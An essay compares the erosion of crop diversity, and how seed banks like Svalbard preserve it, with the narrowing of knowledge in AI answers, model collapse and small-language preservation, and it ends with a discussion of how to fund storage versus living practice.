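Overall, 79% of the studies found some loss. This is the share of studies that found a loss, not the share of diversity lost, and it would have been 100% if every study had found a loss of 1%. *"Almost 80%" is the new 75%*, a post on the crop-diversity blog agro.biodiver.se, stresses how widely the size of the losses varied. Researchers may also prefer to study places where they already suspect a loss. The evidence that landraces are declining is nevertheless strong, although Khoury notes that farmers still grow many of them.

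### Lost from the field, or lost altogether

A variety can vanish from farms but survive in a collection. *Research highlights*, in the journal *The Plant Genome*, describes how Jurado and colleagues compared Fabada beans that a Spanish research service had kept for 30 years with those that farmers grow now. The farmers' beans had become less diverse, and modern cultivars had not caused the decline. Anyone who wants the missing diversity can still get it from the collection, so the loss is much less serious than if no seed remained.

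*Monitoring Genetic Erosion of Aromatic and Medicinal Plant Species in Alentejo* reports on losses of coriander and two kinds of pennyroyal in southern Portugal. Researchers recorded who grew the plants in 2002–2003, then returned to the same populations in 2011. They estimated the risk of erosion for the cultivated plants at about a third. The main cause of loss, at 67%, was the grower's death. Other populations disappeared because growers moved away or became too old to farm. The researchers believe the local custom of giving seeds and cuttings to neighbours slowed the decline.

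Knowledge can be lost in the same ways. A whole source, such as a language or a craft tradition, can disappear, as a named variety can. A particular fact or technique can disappear even while the number of sources grows, because a thousand new web pages may repeat the same ten claims. A fact can also remain in a library where nobody looks for it. Counting web pages or books would therefore be a misleading way to measure how much knowledge survives, just as counting the names in a seed catalogue is a misleading way to measure crop diversity.

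### The range of claims in AI answers

*What and Whose Knowledge?*, by Dustin Wright and colleagues, counts claims instead. The researchers tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics. Thirty were general, such as nuclear weapons, and 125 were historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They gave every model 200 requests about each topic, such as to write an essay about it. The models answered once from what they had learned in training and once with retrieval, in which software gave them relevant passages from web pages.

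This produced 1.7 million answers. Another AI model split them into 70 million claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated the diversity of each model's claims on a topic with a formula from ecology:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. The result is an effective number of claims. If a model makes four claims equally often, it is 4. If one claim accounts for 97% of what the model produces and the other three for 1% each, it is about 1.2, because most users will only ever see the first.

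In every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen, newer versions tended to be more diverse than older ones, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This eases the worry raised by Peterson's simulation, in which the AI's range never widens. But no model matched the first 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged an effective 2,621 claims per topic, while the search results averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) wrongly says that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information; the correct figure is about 16%.) The true gap may be larger, because there were too few search results to estimate their full range.

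The comparison measures the variety of claims that many people see collectively, so one person may still learn more from a single chatbot answer than from a single web page. It also counts false claims the same as true ones, so some of the extra variety on the web may be error. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more of their training text, and perhaps partly because they are right more often. Checking the claims for accuracy could separate useful variety from mistakes.

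Retrieval raised the average number of effective claims from roughly 940 to 1,600, but unevenly. General topics and those from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained most. The researchers searched as if from the United States, and countries gained more when the search results about them were more varied (correlation 0.73). An assistant that searches the web can therefore pass on more of what is easy to find in English and still miss what people have written elsewhere.

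Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language for eight countries. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local ones more for none. The requests were in English, so the comparison does not show what people who ask in Japanese or Portuguese would get.

The study provides little evidence about minority knowledge, because it included only topics with a reasonably developed article in English Wikipedia. All eight local languages also have large Wikipedias. The gap could be much wider for a small language or a farming practice that hardly anyone has written about.

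### When models learn from models

If AI-written pages fill the web, retrieval will stop adding variety, and new models will train on the output of old ones, which can cause model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. The later models first lost rare content and then produced nonsense. Given a passage about medieval church towers, one ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

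Rare content disappears first because a limited sample can miss it. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions an old way of preserving fish, and each new model trains on 20,000 documents written by the previous one. On average, two of these will mention the method, but there is a 14% chance that none will, in which case no later model can learn it. Even if every model reproduces its training data's proportions perfectly, the method has about a 71% chance of disappearing within ten generations. Small plant populations lose rare genes in the same way, which is one reason seed banks lose diversity when they grow only a few plants to renew their stock.

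The experiment assumed that each generation's text replaced what came before. In practice, developers can keep the old text and add the new. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that this makes a great difference. In a simple statistical model, if c is the error after training on real data, then after n rounds of training the error is

nc if new data replace the old

c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if new data are added to the old

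After ten rounds, the first is 10c and the second is about 1.55c. The second never exceeds 1.65c, however many rounds follow. The researchers found the same contrast when they trained small language models and image generators. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original data.

This is a good reply to the prediction that AI will inevitably collapse, but it does not settle what happens to rare knowledge. If each round adds as much AI-generated text as the original collection held, real text makes up an eleventh of the total after ten rounds. Training on everything also becomes more expensive each time. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues found that if developers instead train on a fixed-size sample of the growing collection, quality declines gradually. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even a small share of AI-generated data can stop a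 model from improving as its training data grow. These researchers do not all mean the same thing by "collapse", and a model that stops improving is far better than one that produces nonsense. They all mainly measure average performance, which could stay high while a model loses rare knowledge, such as how to preserve fish.

### Dividing the data among more models

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested whether having several models would help. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its own share and generated new text. The researchers then pooled and shuffled the new text, divided it again and repeated the process for ten rounds. They judged the models by how well they predicted real Wikipedia text not used in training.

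Dividing the data among 16 models made them start badly, because each learned from only a sixteenth of it. A single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly as it kept learning from its own text. The 16 models improved over later rounds because each received text from others that had learned different things. Averaged over all ten rounds, four models did best.

An early version of the paper presented this as an optimum amount of diversity, but the current version finds that the best number of models rises with the number of rounds. A single model was best for no more than two or three rounds, depending on the type of model. With a larger model, 16 copies did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in every round helped the single model most and narrowed the differences, but the best number of models still rose with the number of rounds.

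If this holds for commercial models, training one model on all the data will produce the best assistant this year, but the harm will appear several model generations later. The same kind of delay hid the damage in German forests. But commercial developers mix in far more real text and filter what they generate, so their models may never reach the point where dividing the data gives better results.

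### Small languages and local practice

Rare knowledge is most at risk in small languages. In 2021 Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte analysed about 12,500 medicinal uses of plants recorded among speakers of 236 Indigenous languages in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea. More than three-quarters of the uses were known in only one language. In North America and Amazonia, threatened languages accounted for over 86% of this unique knowledge, but few of the plants were threatened. Some uses may seem unique only because nobody asked speakers of neighbouring languages about them, and the study did not test whether the remedies work. Even so, it suggests that knowledge of how to use the plants will often disappear before the plants do.

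People were giving up small languages long before chatbots became popular in 2022, usually for larger ones that offered better schooling or work. AI could speed up the loss by making the large languages even more useful, and it has already damaged some of the written record. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2025 that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of the Greenlandic Wikipedia, many of them with machine translation. Kenneth Wehr, who ran it, asked for it to be closed.

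A thousand machine-translated articles would add about 0.01% to the English Wikipedia, but they would make up half of a Wikipedia that already had only a thousand articles. A language with such a small Wikipedia has little other text online, so later models would learn from the translation mistakes. The advice to keep the original data and add to it is of limited use when there is so little original data. Brian Thompson and colleagues found in 2024 that machine translations already make up a large share of the web text in many less common languages.

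AI can also help preserve rare knowledge. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech from volunteers in ten days and used the recordings to build software that transcribes Māori. Such software can make old recordings searchable, so that people can find what their grandparents said about fishing or medicine. It works best where enough speakers remain to make the recordings and correct the results.

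### How to measure a real loss

Even for crops, researchers rarely measure the same thing twice. The FAO noted in its second global report that only a few countries had supplied data that could be compared directly with 1996's, and *Our shared global responsibility* reports that crop diversity is still not routinely monitored. The Portuguese survey is a better model than most larger studies, because the researchers returned to the same plants and asked why some had disappeared.

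A study of knowledge could do the same. Researchers would start with several thousand useful facts and practices that particular people knew before ChatGPT's release, including some from small languages. Every few years they would check whether those people or their successors still knew and used each one, whether a record of it survived, and whether AI assistants mentioned it in reply to an ordinary question in the local language. They would count practices that survive only in an archive separately from those that have left no trace. They would also have to look for new practices, to avoid repeating the mistake of counting the vegetable varieties that vanished and ignoring those that replaced them.

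To find out whether AI caused practices to be lost, researchers would compare communities that adopted it early with similar ones that adopted it late. Suppose a third of the practices would fall out of use within eight years without AI, and AI raised that to 38%. Detecting the difference would take about 1,400 practices in each group, and more if many of them depended on the same few people. The first interviews are urgent because later surveys cannot recover knowledge that people never shared with anyone.

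## Whether storing diversity is enough

Seed banks can bring back a crop variety that has disappeared from farms if someone collected its seeds and kept them alive. But stored seeds don't adapt to new conditions, and a freezer can't preserve farmers' skill in growing and using a plant. Archives of human writing can rescue knowledge in much the same way, with similar limits.

### How a seed bank works

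Collectors take seeds from many plants in a field to avoid missing rare variants. If 5% of the plants carry a useful variant, a collector who takes seed from 59 randomly chosen plants has a 95% chance of including at least one carrier.

Staff dry the seeds until water makes up 3–7% of their weight, seal them in airtight packets and freeze them at about −18°C. Hay, Ellis and colleagues (2026) report in *Reconsidering how to dry orthodox seeds for improved ex situ conservation outcomes* that decades of records show this works, but that small differences in drying can greatly affect how long seeds survive. They calculate that over 85% of foxglove seeds dried in air at 15% humidity would still be alive after 60 years in a freezer, whereas seeds dried at 35% humidity would all be dead within 30. They recommend a short spell of warm drying before the usual cool drying, which could make many seeds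 last longer.

Freezing slows the ageing of seeds but doesn't stop it, so seed bank staff sprout a small batch from each sample every few years or decades. If germination falls below 85% of its original level, or there are too few seeds left for about three sowings, they grow plants from the sample and harvest fresh seed. They try not to do this often, because a small planting can lose rare variants and stray pollen can mix varieties. They also send a duplicate to another seed bank in case of fire, war or a long power cut.

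The latest worldwide figures are in FAO's *The Third Report on The State of the World's Plant Genetic Resources* (2025). More than 850 seed banks and similar collections hold 5.9 million samples, including about 1.5 million of landraces. At the end of 2022, 41% of the samples had a duplicate elsewhere, up from 15% in 2014. About a quarter of the duplicated samples belong to one British collection of *Arabidopsis*, a weed that geneticists use in the laboratory. Without that collection, the share of samples with a duplicate is about a third. Among national collections, the share is 62% in North America but only 7% in Asia and 5% in North Africa.

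The main store for duplicates is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island. It holds over 1.4 million samples from more than 130 seed banks, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026). In October 2026 it received another 16,000, including 773 from Ukraine. Norway charges nothing for storage. The seeds still belong to whoever deposited them, and the vault has room for 4.5 million samples (张, *挪威斯瓦尔巴种子库新增逾1.6万份样本*, 2026).

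### The seeds from Aleppo

The vault has already proved useful once. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept a large collection of wheat, barley, lentils and other crops near Aleppo, Syria. Between 2008 and 2014, partly during the civil war, its staff sent Svalbard duplicates of 116,476 samples, about 80% of the collection, according to ICARDA. By 2015 they could no longer run the Aleppo site and asked for the duplicates back.

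ICARDA withdrew 38,071 samples from Svalbard in 2015, 54,356 in 2017 and the remaining 24,049 in 2019, and planted them in Lebanon and Morocco. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* reports that the seeds from the first two withdrawals germinated well. Botany One's *Syrian seed rescue a triumph of international cooperation* (2020) reports that staff multiplied more than 30,000 samples a year from 2016, and that breeders and researchers could order over 83,000 of them by the end of 2019. By then ICARDA had sent 71,229 fresh duplicates back to Svalbard.

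The vault alone would not have saved everything, because roughly 29,000 samples had no duplicate there. ICARDA had also placed duplicates in other seed banks. In the Italian Trade Agency's *REHABILITATION OF ICARDA'S GENE BANK IN SYRIA BOOSTS FOOD SECURITY* (2026), an ICARDA manager says the Aleppo site lost its whole original collection but that fewer than 2,000 samples disappeared altogether. Looters raided Iraq's seed bank after the US invasion of 2003, and the country lost thousands of heirloom seeds, Syria Direct reports.

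Even this successful rescue took more than four years, because growers have to raise several harvests from a packet of a few hundred seeds before there are enough to share. Text is far easier to restore, because a library can copy its books repeatedly without using up the originals.

### Seeds that nobody regrows or requests

Many seed banks cannot regrow their samples fast enough. In the 85 countries that gave FAO figures, 24% of samples needed regrowing at the end of 2019, and more than half of those had no funding for it. The countries had regrown about 780,000 samples in the previous eight years. At that pace, each sample is regrown about once every 25 years. That is frequent enough for well-dried seeds that live for decades, but it leaves little capacity to clear a backlog of nearly 600,000 samples. Albania reported that about half of its samples had never been regrown, and Yemen said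 it had been unable to test or regrow seeds since its war began. A seed bank with too few seeds of a variety also can't spare any for a duplicate, so the samples most in need of a backup may be the least likely to have one.

Poor records make stored seeds less useful. The country of origin is recorded for only about 70% of the world's samples, and information on traits such as disease resistance is often missing or not public. FAO also found that seed banks rarely record what farmers knew about a plant. A breeder with 5,000 packets of barley may not know which to try first. Seed requests in Malaysia rose 80% in 2019, mainly because people could find out more about individual samples.

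National seed banks in 87 countries sent out about 159,000 samples a year between 2012 and 2019, mostly to researchers in their own countries. That is a small part of what they hold, but a single resistance gene can justify a seed bank's cost even if nobody needs it for fifty years. Old seed sometimes returns to use. In November 2026, Syria's agricultural research authority recovered 231 samples of century-old bread wheat to improve local varieties (Alawi, 2026, *Siria recupera semillas de trigo de hace un siglo*).

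Seed banks are poorly suited to some crops. Growers propagate bananas, cassava and most fruit trees from cuttings or shoots, so collectors have to keep them as living plants, as tissue in test tubes or in liquid nitrogen. These crops have no equivalent of the Svalbard seed vault, and fewer than 16% of fruit samples have a duplicate.

### Landraces that keep changing

A landrace grown in a field can evolve. Suppose 5% of the plants in a self-pollinating crop carry a variant that helps them survive drought, so they leave 20% more seed each year than the others. If farmers resow part of each harvest, half of the plants will carry the variant after about 16 years, while the share in seed kept in a freezer will still be 5%.

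In 2011, Yves Vigouroux and colleagues reported such a change in pearl millet from Niger. They grew seed collected from farmers in 1976 alongside seed collected from the same villages in 2003. The plants from the 2003 seed matured sooner, which helps when the rains are short, and a gene variant linked to early flowering had become more common. This happened without a breeding programme, but it depended on farmers continuing to sow their own millet through some very dry years.

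Farmers may keep growing a landrace because it tastes better, copes with poor soil or fetches a higher price, but many families would earn more from a modern variety. The benefit of keeping an old one goes mostly to strangers, such as a breeder in another country who one day needs its genes. Ulf Narloch, Unai Pascual and Adam Drucker tested a way to pay for this benefit, inviting farmers' groups in Bolivia and Peru to bid for rewards in return for growing threatened quinoa varieties. They found that buying the most conservation for the money conflicted with sharing the rewards fairly.

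Laws can also restrict how farmers exchange seed. In Kenya, farmers who sold or shared uncertified seed faced up to two years in prison until the High Court struck down those rules in November 2025.

The best-known attempt to keep landraces in use is the Potato Park near Pisac, in the Peruvian Andes, where Quechua communities manage about 9,000 hectares together. In 2004 they made an agreement with the International Potato Center in Lima, which holds one of the world's largest potato collections. The centre later returned about 400 varieties that the area's farmers had lost or that had become diseased. Potatoes build up viruses when farmers replant tubers year after year, and the centre could supply virus-free tubers. In return, its researchers could study how the potatoes performed on the mountain. As the climate warmed, farmers moved their potatoes uphill, but the mountain's height limits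 how far they can move them.

The communities also earn money from the park through tourism, a restaurant and crafts, and put a tenth of that revenue into a shared fund. These are good results, but most published assessments come from organizations that work with the park. Without similar communities for comparison, it is also hard to tell how many varieties would have survived without the park.

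The park's cost is also hard to estimate, because farmers do most of the work themselves. One indication comes from a fund under the international treaty on crop diversity, which in its first round shared about half a million dollars among 11 projects, including one at the park, an average of around $50,000 each. Bonwoo Koo, Philip Pardey and Brian Wright estimated in 2003 that an endowment of $149 million could keep about 666,000 samples in international seed banks forever, or roughly $225 per sample. At that rate, an average grant would have paid for permanent storage of about 220 samples. Storage is cheaper per variety, but the grant also supported people who know how to grow and cook the potatoes. Still, the park could recover its lost varieties only because a collection in Lima had them.

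### Text from before chatbots

The nearest thing to a seed bank for knowledge is an archive of text from before AI writing became common in late 2022. John Graham-Cumming, a programmer, runs a website that lists such collections. He named it after low-background steel, steel made before nuclear tests contaminated the air, which is still useful for sensitive instruments. One collection on his list is even in Svalbard, where the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of computer code on film in a disused coal mine in 2020.

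Archives matter because online text disappears quickly. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the web pages it sampled from 2013 were no longer available ten years later. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, passed one trillion saved pages in October 2025. In June 2025 Harvard's library released nearly a million scanned out-of-copyright books, in more than 250 languages, as training data for AI. Developers can mix such text into their training data to avoid model collapse, an approach that helped in the experiments of Shumailov and Gerstgrasser.

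Text archives have two of the seed banks' weaknesses. They hold only what someone wrote down and someone else collected, and old books record much more about the habits of literate Europeans than about those of Andean potato growers. They also stop at a certain date. A farmer can learn from an archive that ends in 2022 how people stored grain, but not how well the method works against a beetle that arrived in 2025. But copying an archive doesn't lose its rare pages, and a search engine can find one sentence among a billion, whereas a breeder may have to grow thousands of plants to find one gene. Still, storing a rare book does little good if models trained on it keep answering from the thousand common ones.

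### Models for small languages

Models that speakers of a small language use every day are more like a landrace grown in a field than one stored in a seed bank, at least if their makers keep adding new material. Several projects released results in 2025.

| Project | What it produced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| African Next Voices | About 9,000 hours of recorded speech | Covers 18 languages, including talk about farming and health |
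| Meta's Omnilingual ASR | Software that transcribes over 1,600 languages | Fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them |
| Apertus, from Swiss public institutions | An open language model trained on over 1,000 languages | Better than Meta's Llama 3.3 at translating between German and Romansh |

The African recordings cost the Gates Foundation about $2.2 million, or about $120,000 per language. That is far less than the cost of training a leading model, and the recordings can be useful for decades. But a program can transcribe a language without containing its speakers' knowledge. It helps preserve that knowledge if, for example, an old woman can use it to record how she treats a sick goat, and her neighbours can find the recording and try the treatment.

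Apertus is also a test of public models, which governments or universities build and anyone can inspect. Like commercial models, it learned largely from the web, so it may share many of their mistakes despite being public. Its main advantage is that outsiders can check its training data and continue developing it. A small community could add its own texts without waiting for a company to decide that the market was large enough.

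A language survives only if people speak it, however good the software. Te Hiku Media gathered its Māori recordings quickly because New Zealand still had plenty of speakers willing to help, after decades of work by Māori preschools, schools and broadcasters. Funding lessons for children would usually do more for a language than funding another model, though a model could help the teachers.

### Whose seeds and whose words

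When people share seeds or knowledge, someone else may claim to own what they shared. In 1999 an American seed seller, Larry Proctor, patented a yellow bean grown from beans bought in Mexico and demanded payment from companies that imported yellow beans from Mexico. An international seed bank in Colombia showed that it already held nearly identical beans, and Proctor lost the patent after a dispute of about ten years. Storage protected the farmers' claim in this case, but collections also make it easier for companies to find useful genes, and breeders can now work from a published DNA sequence without asking anyone for seeds. The Potato Park's agreement therefore ruled out patents on the potatoes the centre returned.

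Te Hiku Media had a similar complaint about AI. It refused to sell its recordings and licenses them only for uses that benefit Māori. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition program trained on audio gathered online, including 1,381 hours of Māori. Te Hiku objected that outsiders were profiting from the language without permission, after governments had for generations punished children for speaking it. Whisper may make Māori easier to use, but nobody had asked Māori speakers whether they would give their recordings in return, and its mistakes could spread into the written language.

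Such disputes can leave gaps in the archives. In August 2025 Reddit stopped the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been using the archive to get around Reddit's own restrictions. In January 2026 Nieman Lab reported that news publishers were doing the same. Future readers could lose part of the record because of a current dispute over training data. At Svalbard, a depositor's seeds stay sealed until the depositor asks for them. A possible compromise is for text archives to save pages but keep them closed to AI companies for an agreed period.

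Asking permission limits the data developers can use, but they can still train useful models. Apertus's training data excludes websites that opted out of AI training, including copies made before they opted out. Small models trained on the Common Pile, a 2025 collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 models of the same size, which were then two years old. However, openly licensed text comes mostly from institutions that know about licences, so relying on it alone could leave out the communities that archives already miss.

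### Several views in one answer

Pluralistic alignment means training models to represent several defensible views instead of one. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions. A model could set out the range of reasonable answers, take on a particular view when a user asks for it, or give each answer as often as a given population would.

Current models fall well short of representing the range of people's views. In 2025 Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. This also weakens the usual method of tuning, because people who compare two nearly identical answers can't show that they wanted something different. Zhang's team therefore had people choose from answers that were deliberately made different. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,209 Americans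 whether models' answers to 60 questions represented their views. On a scale where 1 means that people of every viewpoint felt represented, eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41.

Better scores would help users notice that others disagree, and some would find out why, which may be most of what is needed to preserve minority opinions. Practical knowledge is harder to preserve this way. If a 500-word answer about storing potatoes covers ten traditions, each gets about 50 words. That is enough to say that Andean farmers freeze and dry them, but not enough to explain how to do it safely, since some bitter varieties are toxic until properly soaked. If a model instead gave each view in proportion to its supporters, a method known to one person in 10,000 would appear in only one answer in 10,000.

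A model also can't represent what it never learned, and whoever decides which views are defensible may reject an untested local remedy as superstition, as colonial foresters dismissed villagers' knowledge. So pluralistic alignment mostly describes minority knowledge, as a seed catalogue describes seeds. It can send people to the source, and doing so often will help keep the knowledge in use, but there must be an archive or a living community to send them to.

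### Dividing the money

The best way to split money between storage and use depends on what a record can restore. Suppose a region has 100 local practices, each with a 3% chance of dying out in any year, so about 46 would be gone after 20 years without support. Recording a practice costs $1,000. Supporting its practitioners for 20 years costs $10,000 and always keeps the practice alive. A funder has $200,000 to spend.

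| Spending | Practices that die out | Of those, practices on record |
|---|---|---|
| Support 20, record none | 36 or 37 | None |
| Record all 100, support 10 | 41 | All |

Recording everything first lets more practices die out, but it is better in the long run if people could later revive more than about one in nine from the records. A rate that high seems likely for recipes or planting calendars. It is much less likely for skills that take years of practice beside an expert, such as judging when to sow from the feel of the soil, so there the money should go to the practitioners. It should also go to them where conditions change quickly, because a record of what worked in 1990 may be no use by 2040.

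Storage also needs a modest sum reliably every year, because seeds keep dying even when a grant falls through. An endowment suits this need well. The Crop Trust's *New FAO Report Checks Up on the Health of Crop Diversity Conservation* (2025) describes one that pays for international seed banks, along with an emergency fund for collections in danger. A national seed bank that cannot afford to regrow a quarter of its samples should probably deal with that backlog before collecting more, except when something is about to disappear. If the last person who knows a practice is 85, someone should record it this year and catalogue it later.
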